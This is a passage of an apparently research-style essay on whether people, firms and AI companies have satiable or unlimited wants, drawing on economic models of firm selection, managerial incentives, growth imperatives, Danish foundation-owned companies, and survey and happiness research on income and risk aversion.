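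Other people may have such an aim but give it only a fixed share of their money. Forethought's 2026 essay observes that people who learn that charities are far more effective than they thought rarely start giving a much larger percentage of their income. One explanation treats a person as two agents, one that wants only private goods and one that wants only moral ones. Forethought shows that if the two have utility functions of the same form, a standard bargain between them divides any fortune in the same ratio, whether it is $10,000 or $10 billion. But if the moral agent's utility is linear and the private agent's is logarithmic, the moral share grows with wealth.

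The evidence from charity fits more than one account. In the model with b at one ten-millionth, a person with $1 million would give nothing even if the aim became five times cheaper to advance, so a weak response to better charities does not refute the model. But it also predicts that people of ordinary means give nothing to the aim, and many of them do give a little. Those gifts would need another explanation, such as the pleasure of giving.

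### When people share an unlimited aim

People with linear aims may still agree if they want some of the same things. A *moral public good* is something, such as an end to extreme poverty, that many people want for moral reasons and that each values no matter who pays for it. Milton Friedman described the idea in 1962, when he wrote that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did. Paul Christiano's essay *Moral public goods* describes an imaginary kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble cares enough about the peasants to want every noble to give, but not enough to gain by giving alone.

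Forethought applied this to a future in which a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy devoted to a shared good, and places no value on other people's copies. If they act separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each person benefits from a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of their own copies, which makes them 1,000 times better off.

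This agreement makes a grab for everything less attractive, but it doesn't make anybody satiable. Owning all million galaxies and filling them with copies would still be worth 1,000 times as much to a person as the agreement. If a failed attempt would leave the person with nothing, the agreement raises the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile from one in a million to one in a thousand.

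In a more detailed example, Forethought gave each person the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on basic goods, y is spending on copies of oneself, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | The rest | $0 |
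| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone gets 0.025 units from a dollar spent on copies and almost nothing from a dollar spent on the shared good. Under a binding agreement, each dollar a person gives to the shared good brings $10 billion in total, which is worth 0.05 units to them, so they gain more from giving than from buying copies. Copies would be the better choice if fewer than 5 billion people took part.

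The result depends on private wants being linear. If they have diminishing returns instead, one ruler may fund more of the shared good than many people acting separately would. Suppose the aim in the earlier model, ln(c) + b·x, is shared. A single owner of $100 trillion would devote all but $10 million to it, while 10 billion people with $10,000 each would spend everything on themselves.

Voluntary agreements are also fragile, because each person does best if everyone else pays. Forethought modelled contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private one, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. If they value it a hundred-thousandth as much, the contract takes effect about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would get a benefit worth $900 for every $1 they contribute. Forethought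 therefore favours governments that can tax people for shared aims, but this helps only where a government has authority over all the parties.

### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The coin toss shows whether a very rich person has a linear aim. It can't distinguish someone with no unlimited aim from someone who gives such an aim a fixed share, but we can tell these two apart by how they spend.

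| Person with $10 billion | Spending on the unlimited aim | Sure sum worth as much as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear aim, b at one ten-millionth | $9.99 billion | $10.005 billion |
| No unlimited aim | Nothing | $447 million |
| Fixed 5% for the aim | $500 million | $447 million |

One could test whether a person's linear aim is shared by offering a contract that binds many other people to give if this person does. Someone who wants copies of themselves would decline, however many others joined. Someone who also values the shared good would accept once enough others were bound, and someone who gives a fixed share would not increase it. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that if donors truly wanted a world without extreme poverty, we would see more attempts to organise giving collectively. The World Bank and the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income are such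 attempts. Their modest scale is only weak evidence against a shared aim, because free-riding would limit them even if the aim were sincere.

Economists have found a mild version of the predicted change in attitudes to risk. *Why Do Household Portfolio Shares Rise in Wealth?* (Wachter and Yogo, 2010) presents a model in which the value of additional basic goods, such as food at home, falls faster than that of additional luxuries, such as restaurant meals. The model implies that households with higher lasting incomes are less averse to risk. American survey data from 1989 to 2004 fit this prediction. Among households that owned stocks, richer ones held a larger share of their wealth in risky assets. The finding supports mixed desires but doesn't show that any of them is linear, since nobody's appetite for restaurant meals is unlimited.

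In their model, a household may put a smaller share of its wealth into risky assets after a temporary windfall, even though households with permanently higher incomes put in more. A simple test based on windfalls could therefore mislead. Results also depend on which kind of spending researchers measure. *Luxury Goods and the Equity Premium*, by Aït-Sahalia, Parker and Yogo, argues that surveys mostly record basic consumption and so overstate the risk aversion needed to explain stock returns. The most useful evidence would come from what people bought or irrevocably gave away after their wealth rose permanently from a few million dollars to several billion.

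## Theory: does competition force firms to seek unlimited profit?

A company can keep seeking more wealth even if each of its owners would be content with a limited amount. Suppose a thousand people own a firm in equal parts, and none of them has any use for more than $10 million. Once the firm has paid out $10 billion, another billion does nothing for them. But directors usually judge an investment by how much it adds to the firm's value, and they count each dollar the same however rich the owners are. An owner who has enough can also sell the shares to someone who wants more, and will want a good price for them. The firm's pursuit of profit therefore has no limit unless someone sets one, as OpenAI did when it capped its investors' returns.

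Diversified shareholders also want companies to accept risks that they would refuse if all their wealth were at stake. Suppose a project has an even chance of raising a company's value by 60% or cutting it by half, for an average gain of 5%. If an owner with a relative risk aversion of 2 has all their wealth in the company, the project is as bad for them as a certain loss of 24%. If they have only 1% of their wealth in it, the project is as good as a certain gain of 94% of the average. A cautious investor with a hundred such holdings therefore wants each company to act almost as if utility were linear.

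This reasoning assumes that each company is a small part of the investor's wealth and that the companies' fortunes are largely independent. Neither is true of an AI company that might come to produce much of the world's output, or cause a disaster that ruined the investor's other holdings too. Its shareholders would have good reason to want caution, but their wishes would make little difference if competition eliminated every cautious firm.

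### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists explain business behaviour by asking which firms survive, whatever their managers intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling. In the same way, only firms that make profits stay in business.

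Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the argument in 1953. Firms behave in different ways, whether through calculation, habit or chance. Those whose behaviour happens to come close to maximising profit prosper and can expand, while the others lose resources and need outside money to survive. Takeovers add to the pressure, because a firm that could make more profit is worth more to a buyer who would pursue it. Eventually the surviving firms act as if they were maximising profit, whatever the people inside them want. If Friedman was right, a satiable owner who told the managers to stop at a comfortable income would lose the business to someone who wanted more.

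Alchian's own claim was weaker, as *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out. To survive, a firm needs only to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. Suppose two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its players were tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

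A firm can also grow more slowly than a rival without failing. Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 20% a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half. After 50 years the first is 78 times as large as the second, but the second has still grown more than a hundredfold, and a satiable owner would be content with that. This kind of selection leaves most of the economy to firms that never stop reinvesting, but it doesn't make satiable firms want more. Falling behind does put a firm out of business when it needs a minimum size to survive, as a developer of leading AI models may, because each model costs so much to train.

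### Why the survivors may not be maximisers

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's reasoning in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple models of an evolving industry and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain some of the conditions under which selection favours firms that maximise profit. Some firms must already be doing so. Winter and Richard Nelson later showed that maximisers come to dominate if all firms have the same technology, prices stay fixed and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. But prices change as some firms expand and others shrink, so the most profitable way to behave can change too. In Blume and Easley's earlier model, inefficient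 firms can drive out efficient ones.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that a firm that maximises profit is almost certain to fail eventually, while firms with other aims may survive forever. They define profit as the expected value today of everything the firm will ever pay out. They assume that earnings vary randomly, every course of action carries risk, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They also assume that returns to additional capital diminish and that investors are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payout.

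In the simplest case, a firm has starting capital y and average annual earnings m, and the variance of those earnings is s. If it pays out a constant amount w each year, and w is less than m, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y / s].

Suppose the firm starts with $50 million and earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Investors discount future payouts at 5% a year.

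| Payout rule | Chance of never failing | Value today of all payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | $0 |
| $5 million a year | 71% | $80 million |
| $8 million a year | 39% | $106 million |
| Everything above a reserve of $84 million | 0% | $164 million |

The last rule maximises profit. Money kept in the firm insures it against losses, but each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Once the reserve reaches $84 million, the next dollar is worth more to investors if they receive it, so the firm pays it out. Because the reserve never grows beyond that point, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. A firm that pays out a steady $5 million adds to its capital on average, and may grow too large for any plausible run of losses to ruin it.

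The profit maximiser in this example lasts 116 years on average. If one firm of each kind started every year, after 1,000 years there would be about 116 profit maximisers and more than 700 firms paying out $5 million. Selection against maximisers would therefore be far too slow to have much effect on a technology that develops within decades.

Investors must also be willing to fund a firm that offers them only $80 million when another would offer $164 million. Dutta and Radner answer that a firm has to match only the going rate of return. If firms differ in productivity, the better ones can pay that rate and still have money left for other aims. If rivals could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximisers, and Friedman's argument would hold. The model leaves out takeovers, although a buyer who changed the payout rule could gain up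 to $84 million at the start and more as the firm hoarded cash. Dutta and Radner think the threat of a takeover would restrain hoarding but might not end it, because takeover battles are expensive and can destroy valuable know-how.

The maximiser in this model wants unlimited money for its owners but stops growing at $84 million. The firm paying $5 million may want only to survive, yet its capital tends to grow without end, much as a state that seeks only security may keep arming. The maximiser's limit also depends on diminishing returns. If every extra dollar of computing power kept earning as much as the last, a profit-maximising AI company would have no reason to stop growing.

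### Managers who want size

Managers may want something other than profit. *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967) compares theories of this kind with the standard one. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers of large companies maximise sales, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm makes each unit for $20 and can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars. Its profit peaks at $1,600, when it sells 40 units, and its sales revenue peaks when it sells 50. Baumol's manager would sell 50 units and accept a profit of $1,500, if that satisfied shareholders. Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers instead pursue growth, until more of it would lower the share price enough to invite a takeover. Marris's manager would keep expanding into new markets, while Baumol's has a stopping point in any given market.

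In 1986, Michael Jensen described a conflict over *free cash flow*, the money left after a firm has funded every investment worth making. Shareholders want it returned to them, but managers often prefer to keep it because a bigger company brings them more power and usually more pay, much as some economists suppose that officials seek bigger budgets. Baumol and Marris treated the pursuit of size as managers' normal aim, whereas Jensen predicted that it would do most harm in firms with plenty of cash and few good uses for it. He saw debt as a remedy because it forces managers to pay cash out.

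Firms that receive money for reasons unrelated to their prospects offer a test of these ideas. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) followed eleven companies that had won or settled lawsuits. The awards did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, so managers serving shareholders should have returned most of the money to them. The evidence was more consistent with managers who wanted to keep their firms alive and independent and to stay in charge. *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) used a larger sample and found that firms with excess cash were more likely to attempt takeovers. Judging by share prices, these bidders destroyed about seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held.

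A third test gave a different result. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) compared factories whose parent companies gained this protection with other factories. The protected firms built fewer new factories, although managers who wanted empires should have built more. They also closed fewer old factories and paid their workers more, while productivity and profitability fell. Many managers with room to choose seem to have wanted an easier life, which is a want that can be satisfied. The studies are compatible, because spare cash and safety from takeover are different temptations, but together they count against the idea that every manager craves expansion.

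### Is there a growth imperative?

Some economists trace the pressure to the economy as a whole. Kimmich and Wenzlaff (2021), in *The Structure–Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy*, contrast explanations of growth based on insatiable wants with those based on economic structure. If a structural explanation is right, the economy might have to keep growing even if everyone in it were content with what they had.

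*Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) examines whether growth is coerced or a matter of political and individual will, considering firms, households and states separately. It identifies technological innovation as the main pressure. When a rival adopts a cheaper process, a firm has to invest in it too or lose its customers, even if its owners would have been happy to carry on as before. The paper does not blame competition alone, and an earlier review, *Fear of stagnation?* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017), concluded that neither commercial competition nor the expectation of profit amounts to a growth imperative.

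In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this line of thought to AI from the standpoint of post-growth economics, which rejects rising output as a goal for rich countries. They argue that AI companies are in an arms race driven by growth in profits, data and market dominance, and that systems developed in such an economy may learn to pursue endless growth themselves. They propose *satisficing* instead, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. They would cap the use of resources such as energy and computing power, and turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits.

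Their account of the companies' incentives is plausible, but an incentive to grow is weaker than an imperative. A firm that has to keep up with its rivals could safely stop growing if they all stopped, so an enforceable agreement might remove the pressure without replacing the whole economic system. A firm can also adopt a better process without growing, by making the same output with fewer inputs. The claim that a growing economy leads to AI systems that pursue growth needs separate evidence, because developers choose what to train a system on and what to reward, and few reward it for raising national output.

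Changing who owns a laboratory would not guarantee that it would be content with limited wealth either. A non-profit laboratory that wanted to cure as many people as possible could use any amount of money, and laboratories owned by rival states might compete as hard as private ones. *Defining growth dependence* notes that many scholars think modern societies could not function without economic growth. Even if jobs and pensions do depend on growth, it does not follow that any particular company must grow.

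### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark is a test of whether firms with other aims can survive. An *industrial foundation* is a self-governing body that owns a business but has no owners or members itself. According to *Industrial Foundations and Danish Society* (2023), such foundations own the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group A. P. Moller-Maersk, at one time the two largest Danish companies by market value. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* reports that companies in which foundations hold significant stakes make up half of the C20, an index of Denmark's largest listed companies.

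*The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) describes foundations as long-term owners that value a company's survival above short-term gains or dividends. Standard theory predicts that their companies will be inefficient, since no outside owner can profit by correcting the managers. Yet Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned firms did slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* adds that foundation-owned companies finance themselves more conservatively and survive at higher rates. The higher survival rates fit Dutta and Radner's model, in which firms that keep larger reserves are more likely to survive.

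The comparison probably makes foundation ownership look better than it is, because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a thriving company than a failing one. Foundations may also choose industries where patient owners do better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which is not guaranteed. Still, foundation-owned companies have sold drugs and shipping in world markets for decades, so competition evidently does not eliminate every firm whose owner puts something else before profit.

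It is less clear that any of these foundations would be content with limited wealth. A foundation that pays for medical research can always pay for more, and foundation ownership has not kept Novo Nordisk small. An owner willing to tell a thriving company to stop growing would be better evidence, but the Danish studies were not designed to find one.

### How much room competition leaves

Competition comes closest to forcing firms to seek unlimited profit when rivals can quickly copy the best methods, customers switch readily, and a firm that falls behind cannot cover its fixed costs. Even a firm that would be content with limited profit must then reinvest nearly everything to stay in business. The early race to build advanced AI could be like this for firms without a lead, particularly if each generation of models costs far more than the last and investors can move their money to whichever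 laboratory is ahead.

A firm with a large lead, strong patents or loyal customers can earn less than the maximum profit for years and still pay investors the going return, provided its owners can resist a takeover. It may also give up profit to hurt its rivals. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may outlast profit-maximising rivals through such spite. If a price cut costs the firm $1 million and its only rival $3 million, the firm loses profit but becomes more likely to outlast the rival. A dominant AI company could likewise share its gains, let its managers live comfortably or drive out its competitors, so the wants of whoever controls it matter most once competition has weakened.

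## Surveys: how much money people say they want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not they could ever achieve it, and to choose how much money they would have in it. The two psychologists worried that people would avoid large sums because they associate them with long hours, risky investments or crime, so they presented the choice as a hypothetical lottery in which every prize was equally easy to win. The eight prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

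In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, and Bain and Bongiorno describe this group as having unlimited wants.

The top prize was no harder to win than the others, so anyone who valued extra money at all should have taken it. Even a satiable person with a relative risk aversion of 2, who would get almost nothing from the last $99 billion, would still prefer to have it. If the answers were sincere, the 8–39% is therefore an upper limit on how many people are resource-hungry. The people who chose less were more than satiable, because they either saw no use for more money or thought it would make their lives worse, perhaps by bringing envy or danger. Some may instead have given the answer that sounded decent, which is easy when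 no real money is on offer.

These sums are small compared with $100 billion, but not if everyone received them. Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined a world so rich that 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Even that world would take about 13 years to produce $80 quadrillion.

### The minority who chose $100 billion

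People who took the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and put more value on power, success and independence. Their values may matter more than their number. A moderate fortune can buy independence, but power and success depend partly on having more than others, so abundance cannot give them to everyone. People with these values are probably also more common among company founders and political leaders than in the general public. If so, a survey of the public understates how much those founders and leaders would want.

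Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, also found that people who chose the top prize, $100 billion, were more likely to say they would use it to help others. But they gave helping others no more weight when ranking their values than other people did. A few of them may have charitable aims that no sum would satisfy, while others may have only a weak desire to help, which they would act on once the money had covered everything else they wanted.

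Gender, education, social position and a country's level of economic development made little difference to the answers. Culture seemed to matter more. The top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and emphasize the group more. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20% of people in Britain. China was an exception, as University of Exeter researchers and their colleagues found few people with unlimited wants there. Bain concludes that society can influence how much people want. If so, the share of people with unlimited wants could rise or fall within a generation.

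### Do new wants replace the old ones?

When the survey appeared, some economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked existing evidence that wants are insatiable. They cited the economist Richard Easterlin, who had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The surveys listed ten goods, such as a second car, a holiday home and travel, and people marked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

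Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that Easterlin had analysed selected subsets, such as one age group in one year, and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though people had reported their incomes. Among all 11,865 respondents, about a third had no unmet wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. That proportion grew between the 1970s and the 1990s.

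Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, describes the difficulty of getting the reanalysis published. Some reviewers said that insatiability is a foundation of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain replies that none of them could identify strong evidence in its favour. Others objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want, and Bain answers that nobody had raised this objection to Easterlin's work. One journal's editor, an economics professor, objected instead that hardly any economist believes in literal non-satiation. Bain takes this as proof that textbook authors are misleading their students. This account gives only Bain's side of a dispute over Bain's own paper.

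The objection about the list is sound. A rich family that owns all ten goods may want a yacht, which isn't on the list, so rich people will seem to have fewer unmet wants even if new ones keep appearing. The question about wanting a lot of money avoids this problem and is better evidence for Bain and Bongiorno. Their comparison of richer and poorer people doesn't show how one person's wants change as their income rises, so it doesn't refute all of Easterlin's claim.

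In economic theory, non-satiation means only that some change would always make a person better off, however slightly. This is true even of a satiable person whose utility is −1/y, so we still wouldn't know who is satiable even if one side were entirely right.

### Does happiness stop rising with income?

Other researchers ask people how happy they are and compare the answers with their incomes. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey in which Americans answered yes or no to questions about the previous day, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, but people's overall ratings of their lives kept rising.

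*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 working Americans on their smartphones at random moments and collected 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?", on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suspected the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. More than 80% of the answers from higher earners had already been as positive as those questions allowed, so those people could not report being any happier.

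Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to resolve the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found both patterns in the smartphone data. Among the least happy 15–20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all, perhaps because money does little for bereavement or depression. Among most other people, happiness kept rising at the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three researchers compared the 2010 questions to a dementia test, which can identify ill people but can't rank healthy ones because nearly all of them pass.

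The agreement did not fully settle the question. Bennedsen (2023) estimated the income at which the pattern changes, instead of fixing it at $100,000, and found that happiness was flat above about $200,000, but cautioned that more research is needed.

Whichever shape is right, the relationship between income and happiness is weak. Median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between households earning $15,000 and those earning $250,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

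### People who already have millions

Killingsworth later extended the comparison to the very rich. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he compared his sample of working Americans with two groups from earlier studies: millionaires around the world and members of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

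There is little evidence for the top of this range. The Forbes group appears to come from a 1985 paper by Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, who surveyed 49 people worth more than $125 million each, a threshold well short of a billion. They found that these people were only somewhat happier than neighbours with average incomes.

The data on the millionaires probably come from *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), which analysed two surveys of about 2,000 people each in 17 countries. Extra wealth made very little difference to how satisfied or happy these people were. In the first survey, average satisfaction ranged from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across the bands of wealth, and only people with at least $8 million were more satisfied than those with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. In the second, average happiness ranged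 from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10, and only people with at least $10 million were happier than those with the least wealth. People who had earned their money were slightly happier than people who had inherited it.

Part of Killingsworth's large gap may come from comparing surveys that asked different questions. The millionaires rated how strongly they agreed that they were satisfied with their lives, while his own respondents rated their satisfaction from "not at all" to "extremely." It is easier for people to agree strongly that they are satisfied than to call themselves extremely satisfied.

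Donnelly and colleagues also analysed how much more wealth millionaires said they would need to be happier. Among those who rated their happiness below 10, the most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would raise it by one point. This could mean that they had enough or that no realistic sum would help. The rest named an increase, most often a doubling. Among those who still thought money could get them to a perfect 10, the most common answer was ten times their current wealth.

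People at every level of wealth gave much the same answers about what multiple of their fortune would be enough. Yet people with $10 million were barely happier than people with $1 million. We should therefore doubt the forecasts in the ideal-life survey too, because someone who thinks $10 million would be enough may want $20 million once they have it.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic scale means

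In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth explained that a 10% rise in income goes with the same rise in happiness at any income, and that 10% is more dollars for someone who is rich. An extra dollar therefore goes with a smaller rise in happiness for the rich than for the poor, although headlines about his work can give the impression that money matters equally to both. His data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentages. The psychologist David Myers makes the same point in Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* by plotting the data against ordinary dollars, which turns the line into a curve that flattens out.

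If five points separate $15,000 from $250,000, each doubling of income adds about 1.2 points out of 100. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 takes an extra $50,000 a year. If the line continued to much higher incomes, going from $50 million to $100 million would add the same 1.2 points but take an extra $50 million a year, and multiplying someone's income by a thousand would add about 12 points. There is no plateau, but the gain from each extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. This is the logarithmic case from the theory, in which 1% of a millionfold expansion gives two thirds of the possible gain.

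None of this shows how a windfall would affect a particular person. Happy people are more likely to finish college and be promoted, so part of the link between income and happiness may come from happiness raising income. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives could account for 74% of the link. More money may give people that sense of control, but people who already feel in control may also earn more.

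Lottery winners offer a more direct test, and Donnelly and colleagues describe two small studies of them. In 1978 Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners, whose prizes averaged about $480,000, with people from the same areas and found the winners no happier. Gardner and Oswald (2007) studied 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000. These winners were under more mental stress in the year they won but slightly better off psychologically two years later.

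Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used German and British surveys of the same people, repeated year after year, to remove the effect of lasting differences in personality. The link between income and happiness became about a third weaker but did not disappear, which makes it more likely that income has some real effect on happiness. Errors in reported income probably explain some of the drop.

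People may gain less happiness from a windfall if everyone else gets one too. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* quotes Easterlin and O'Connor's conclusion that richer people are happier at any given time, but that income growth and happiness growth are not significantly related in the long run. Other researchers dispute this, but if it is true, part of the happiness people get from a higher income probably comes from having more than others.

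### From happiness to relative risk aversion

If happiness rises in a straight line with log income, relative risk aversion is 1, so happiness data can be used to estimate relative risk aversion. Layard and colleagues estimated it from six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that happiness depends on income through the utility formula with constant relative risk aversion, adjusted for age, sex, work, education and marriage, and found the value that fitted best. The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37).

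People might squeeze their happiness ratings together near the top of the scale, as they do when rating the length of noises from 1 to 7. That would make the benefit of extra income seem to fall faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found signs of this in the happiness data, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24.

The small difference between 1 and 1.26 has large consequences when wealth expands enormously. The second column of the table shows how much of a total of 1,000,000 units someone who now has 1 unit would need to get 90% of the possible gain. The third compares what a person with average wealth would gain from an equal share and from owning everything, if a world of 8 billion people became 1,000 times richer.

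| Relative risk aversion | Share needed for 90% of the possible gain | Gain from an equal share, as a fraction of the gain from owning everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 23% |
| 1.16 | 2.4% | 67% |
| 1.26 | 0.3% | 83% |
| 1.37 | 0.04% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

At a relative risk aversion of 1.26, a typical person is satiable by most standards, though not by the strictest. This person would need 0.3% of the million units to get 90% of the possible gain, and 31% to get 99%. Even the 0.3% share is far more than people say they want. It is about 3,000 times the person's present holding, so someone living on $50,000 a year would need about $150 million a year. At a relative risk aversion of 2, ten times the present income would be enough for 90% of the gain. That is $500,000 a year, or roughly what $10 million yields at 5%, so the answers of the majority in the ideal-life survey fit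 a risk aversion of 2 better than 1.26.

Estimates from people's choices vary far more than those from happiness. Layard and colleagues mention one study of game shows that put relative risk aversion close to zero, and one of insurance purchases that put it above 10. In *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how spending responds to the returns on savings and investments. Researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates than small ones, which exaggerates the average. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues estimated a mean of 1 for studies in economics and between 2 and 7 for studies in finance. In an earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), they estimated that the average was exaggerated about sevenfold, and noted that studies of stockholders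 tend to find much lower values.

The gap between the two fields matters here because a typical person would be hard to content if the value were 1 but very easy to content if it were 2. Much of the gap may come from methods, since finance researchers usually infer risk aversion from asset prices, while economists more often infer it from the whole economy. Elminejad and colleagues warn that a mean of 1 does not establish logarithmic utility, because people are less willing to shift spending from one year to another than that function implies. Hammitt (2026) argues that every way of estimating how the value of extra money falls as income rises requires strong assumptions, which researchers do not always recognise.

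All these estimates also describe people of fairly ordinary means. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes, and Killingsworth told Nautilus that his data were good up to about $500,000 a year. Anyone who applies their results to a thousandfold expansion has to assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the incomes they observed, and that money will keep buying the same kinds of things.

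Happiness surveys could also miss an unlimited aim. The person in the earlier model spends nothing on such an aim until personal consumption reaches $10 million, so at ordinary incomes they would answer exactly like someone who cares only about consumption. Even at higher incomes, a person may badly want to cure a disease or spread a religion but be no happier after paying for it.

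## Experiments and surveys on relative standing

People may enjoy a higher income for what it buys or because it puts them ahead of others, and happiness surveys cannot easily separate the two. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only if meeting them makes us feel superior to our neighbours. He thought living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that absolute needs might by then be satisfied, in the sense that people would rather devote their energies to something other than making money. He suspected that the desire for superiority was insatiable, because it rises with the general standard of living.

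The economist Fred Hirsch named the objects of that desire positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Examples include top jobs and houses in unspoilt country, which is no longer unspoilt once everybody builds there. Growth makes more of nearly everything else, so Hirsch expected competition to shift towards positional goods. Bostrom takes up Keynes's distinction in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after machines can do all the work. Rivalry over position could keep people striving for money long after they had met their other needs.

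Suppose Anna and Ben have $1 million each, and each wants to be richer than the other. If both fortunes grow at the same rate, whether 3% or 300% a year, they stay equal and neither person is satisfied. If Ben's fortune grows faster, he is satisfied and Anna is not. Multiplying both fortunes by a thousand doesn't change who is richer, so it doesn't change who is satisfied.

Rank also affects how people gamble. If Anna and Ben care only about which of them is richer, and Ben is ahead, Anna loses nothing by falling further behind, so she would stake everything she owns on a 1% chance of overtaking him. Ben would refuse almost any risk. But if each wanted only to be no poorer than the other, both would be content with a tie.

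### What people would give up to be ahead

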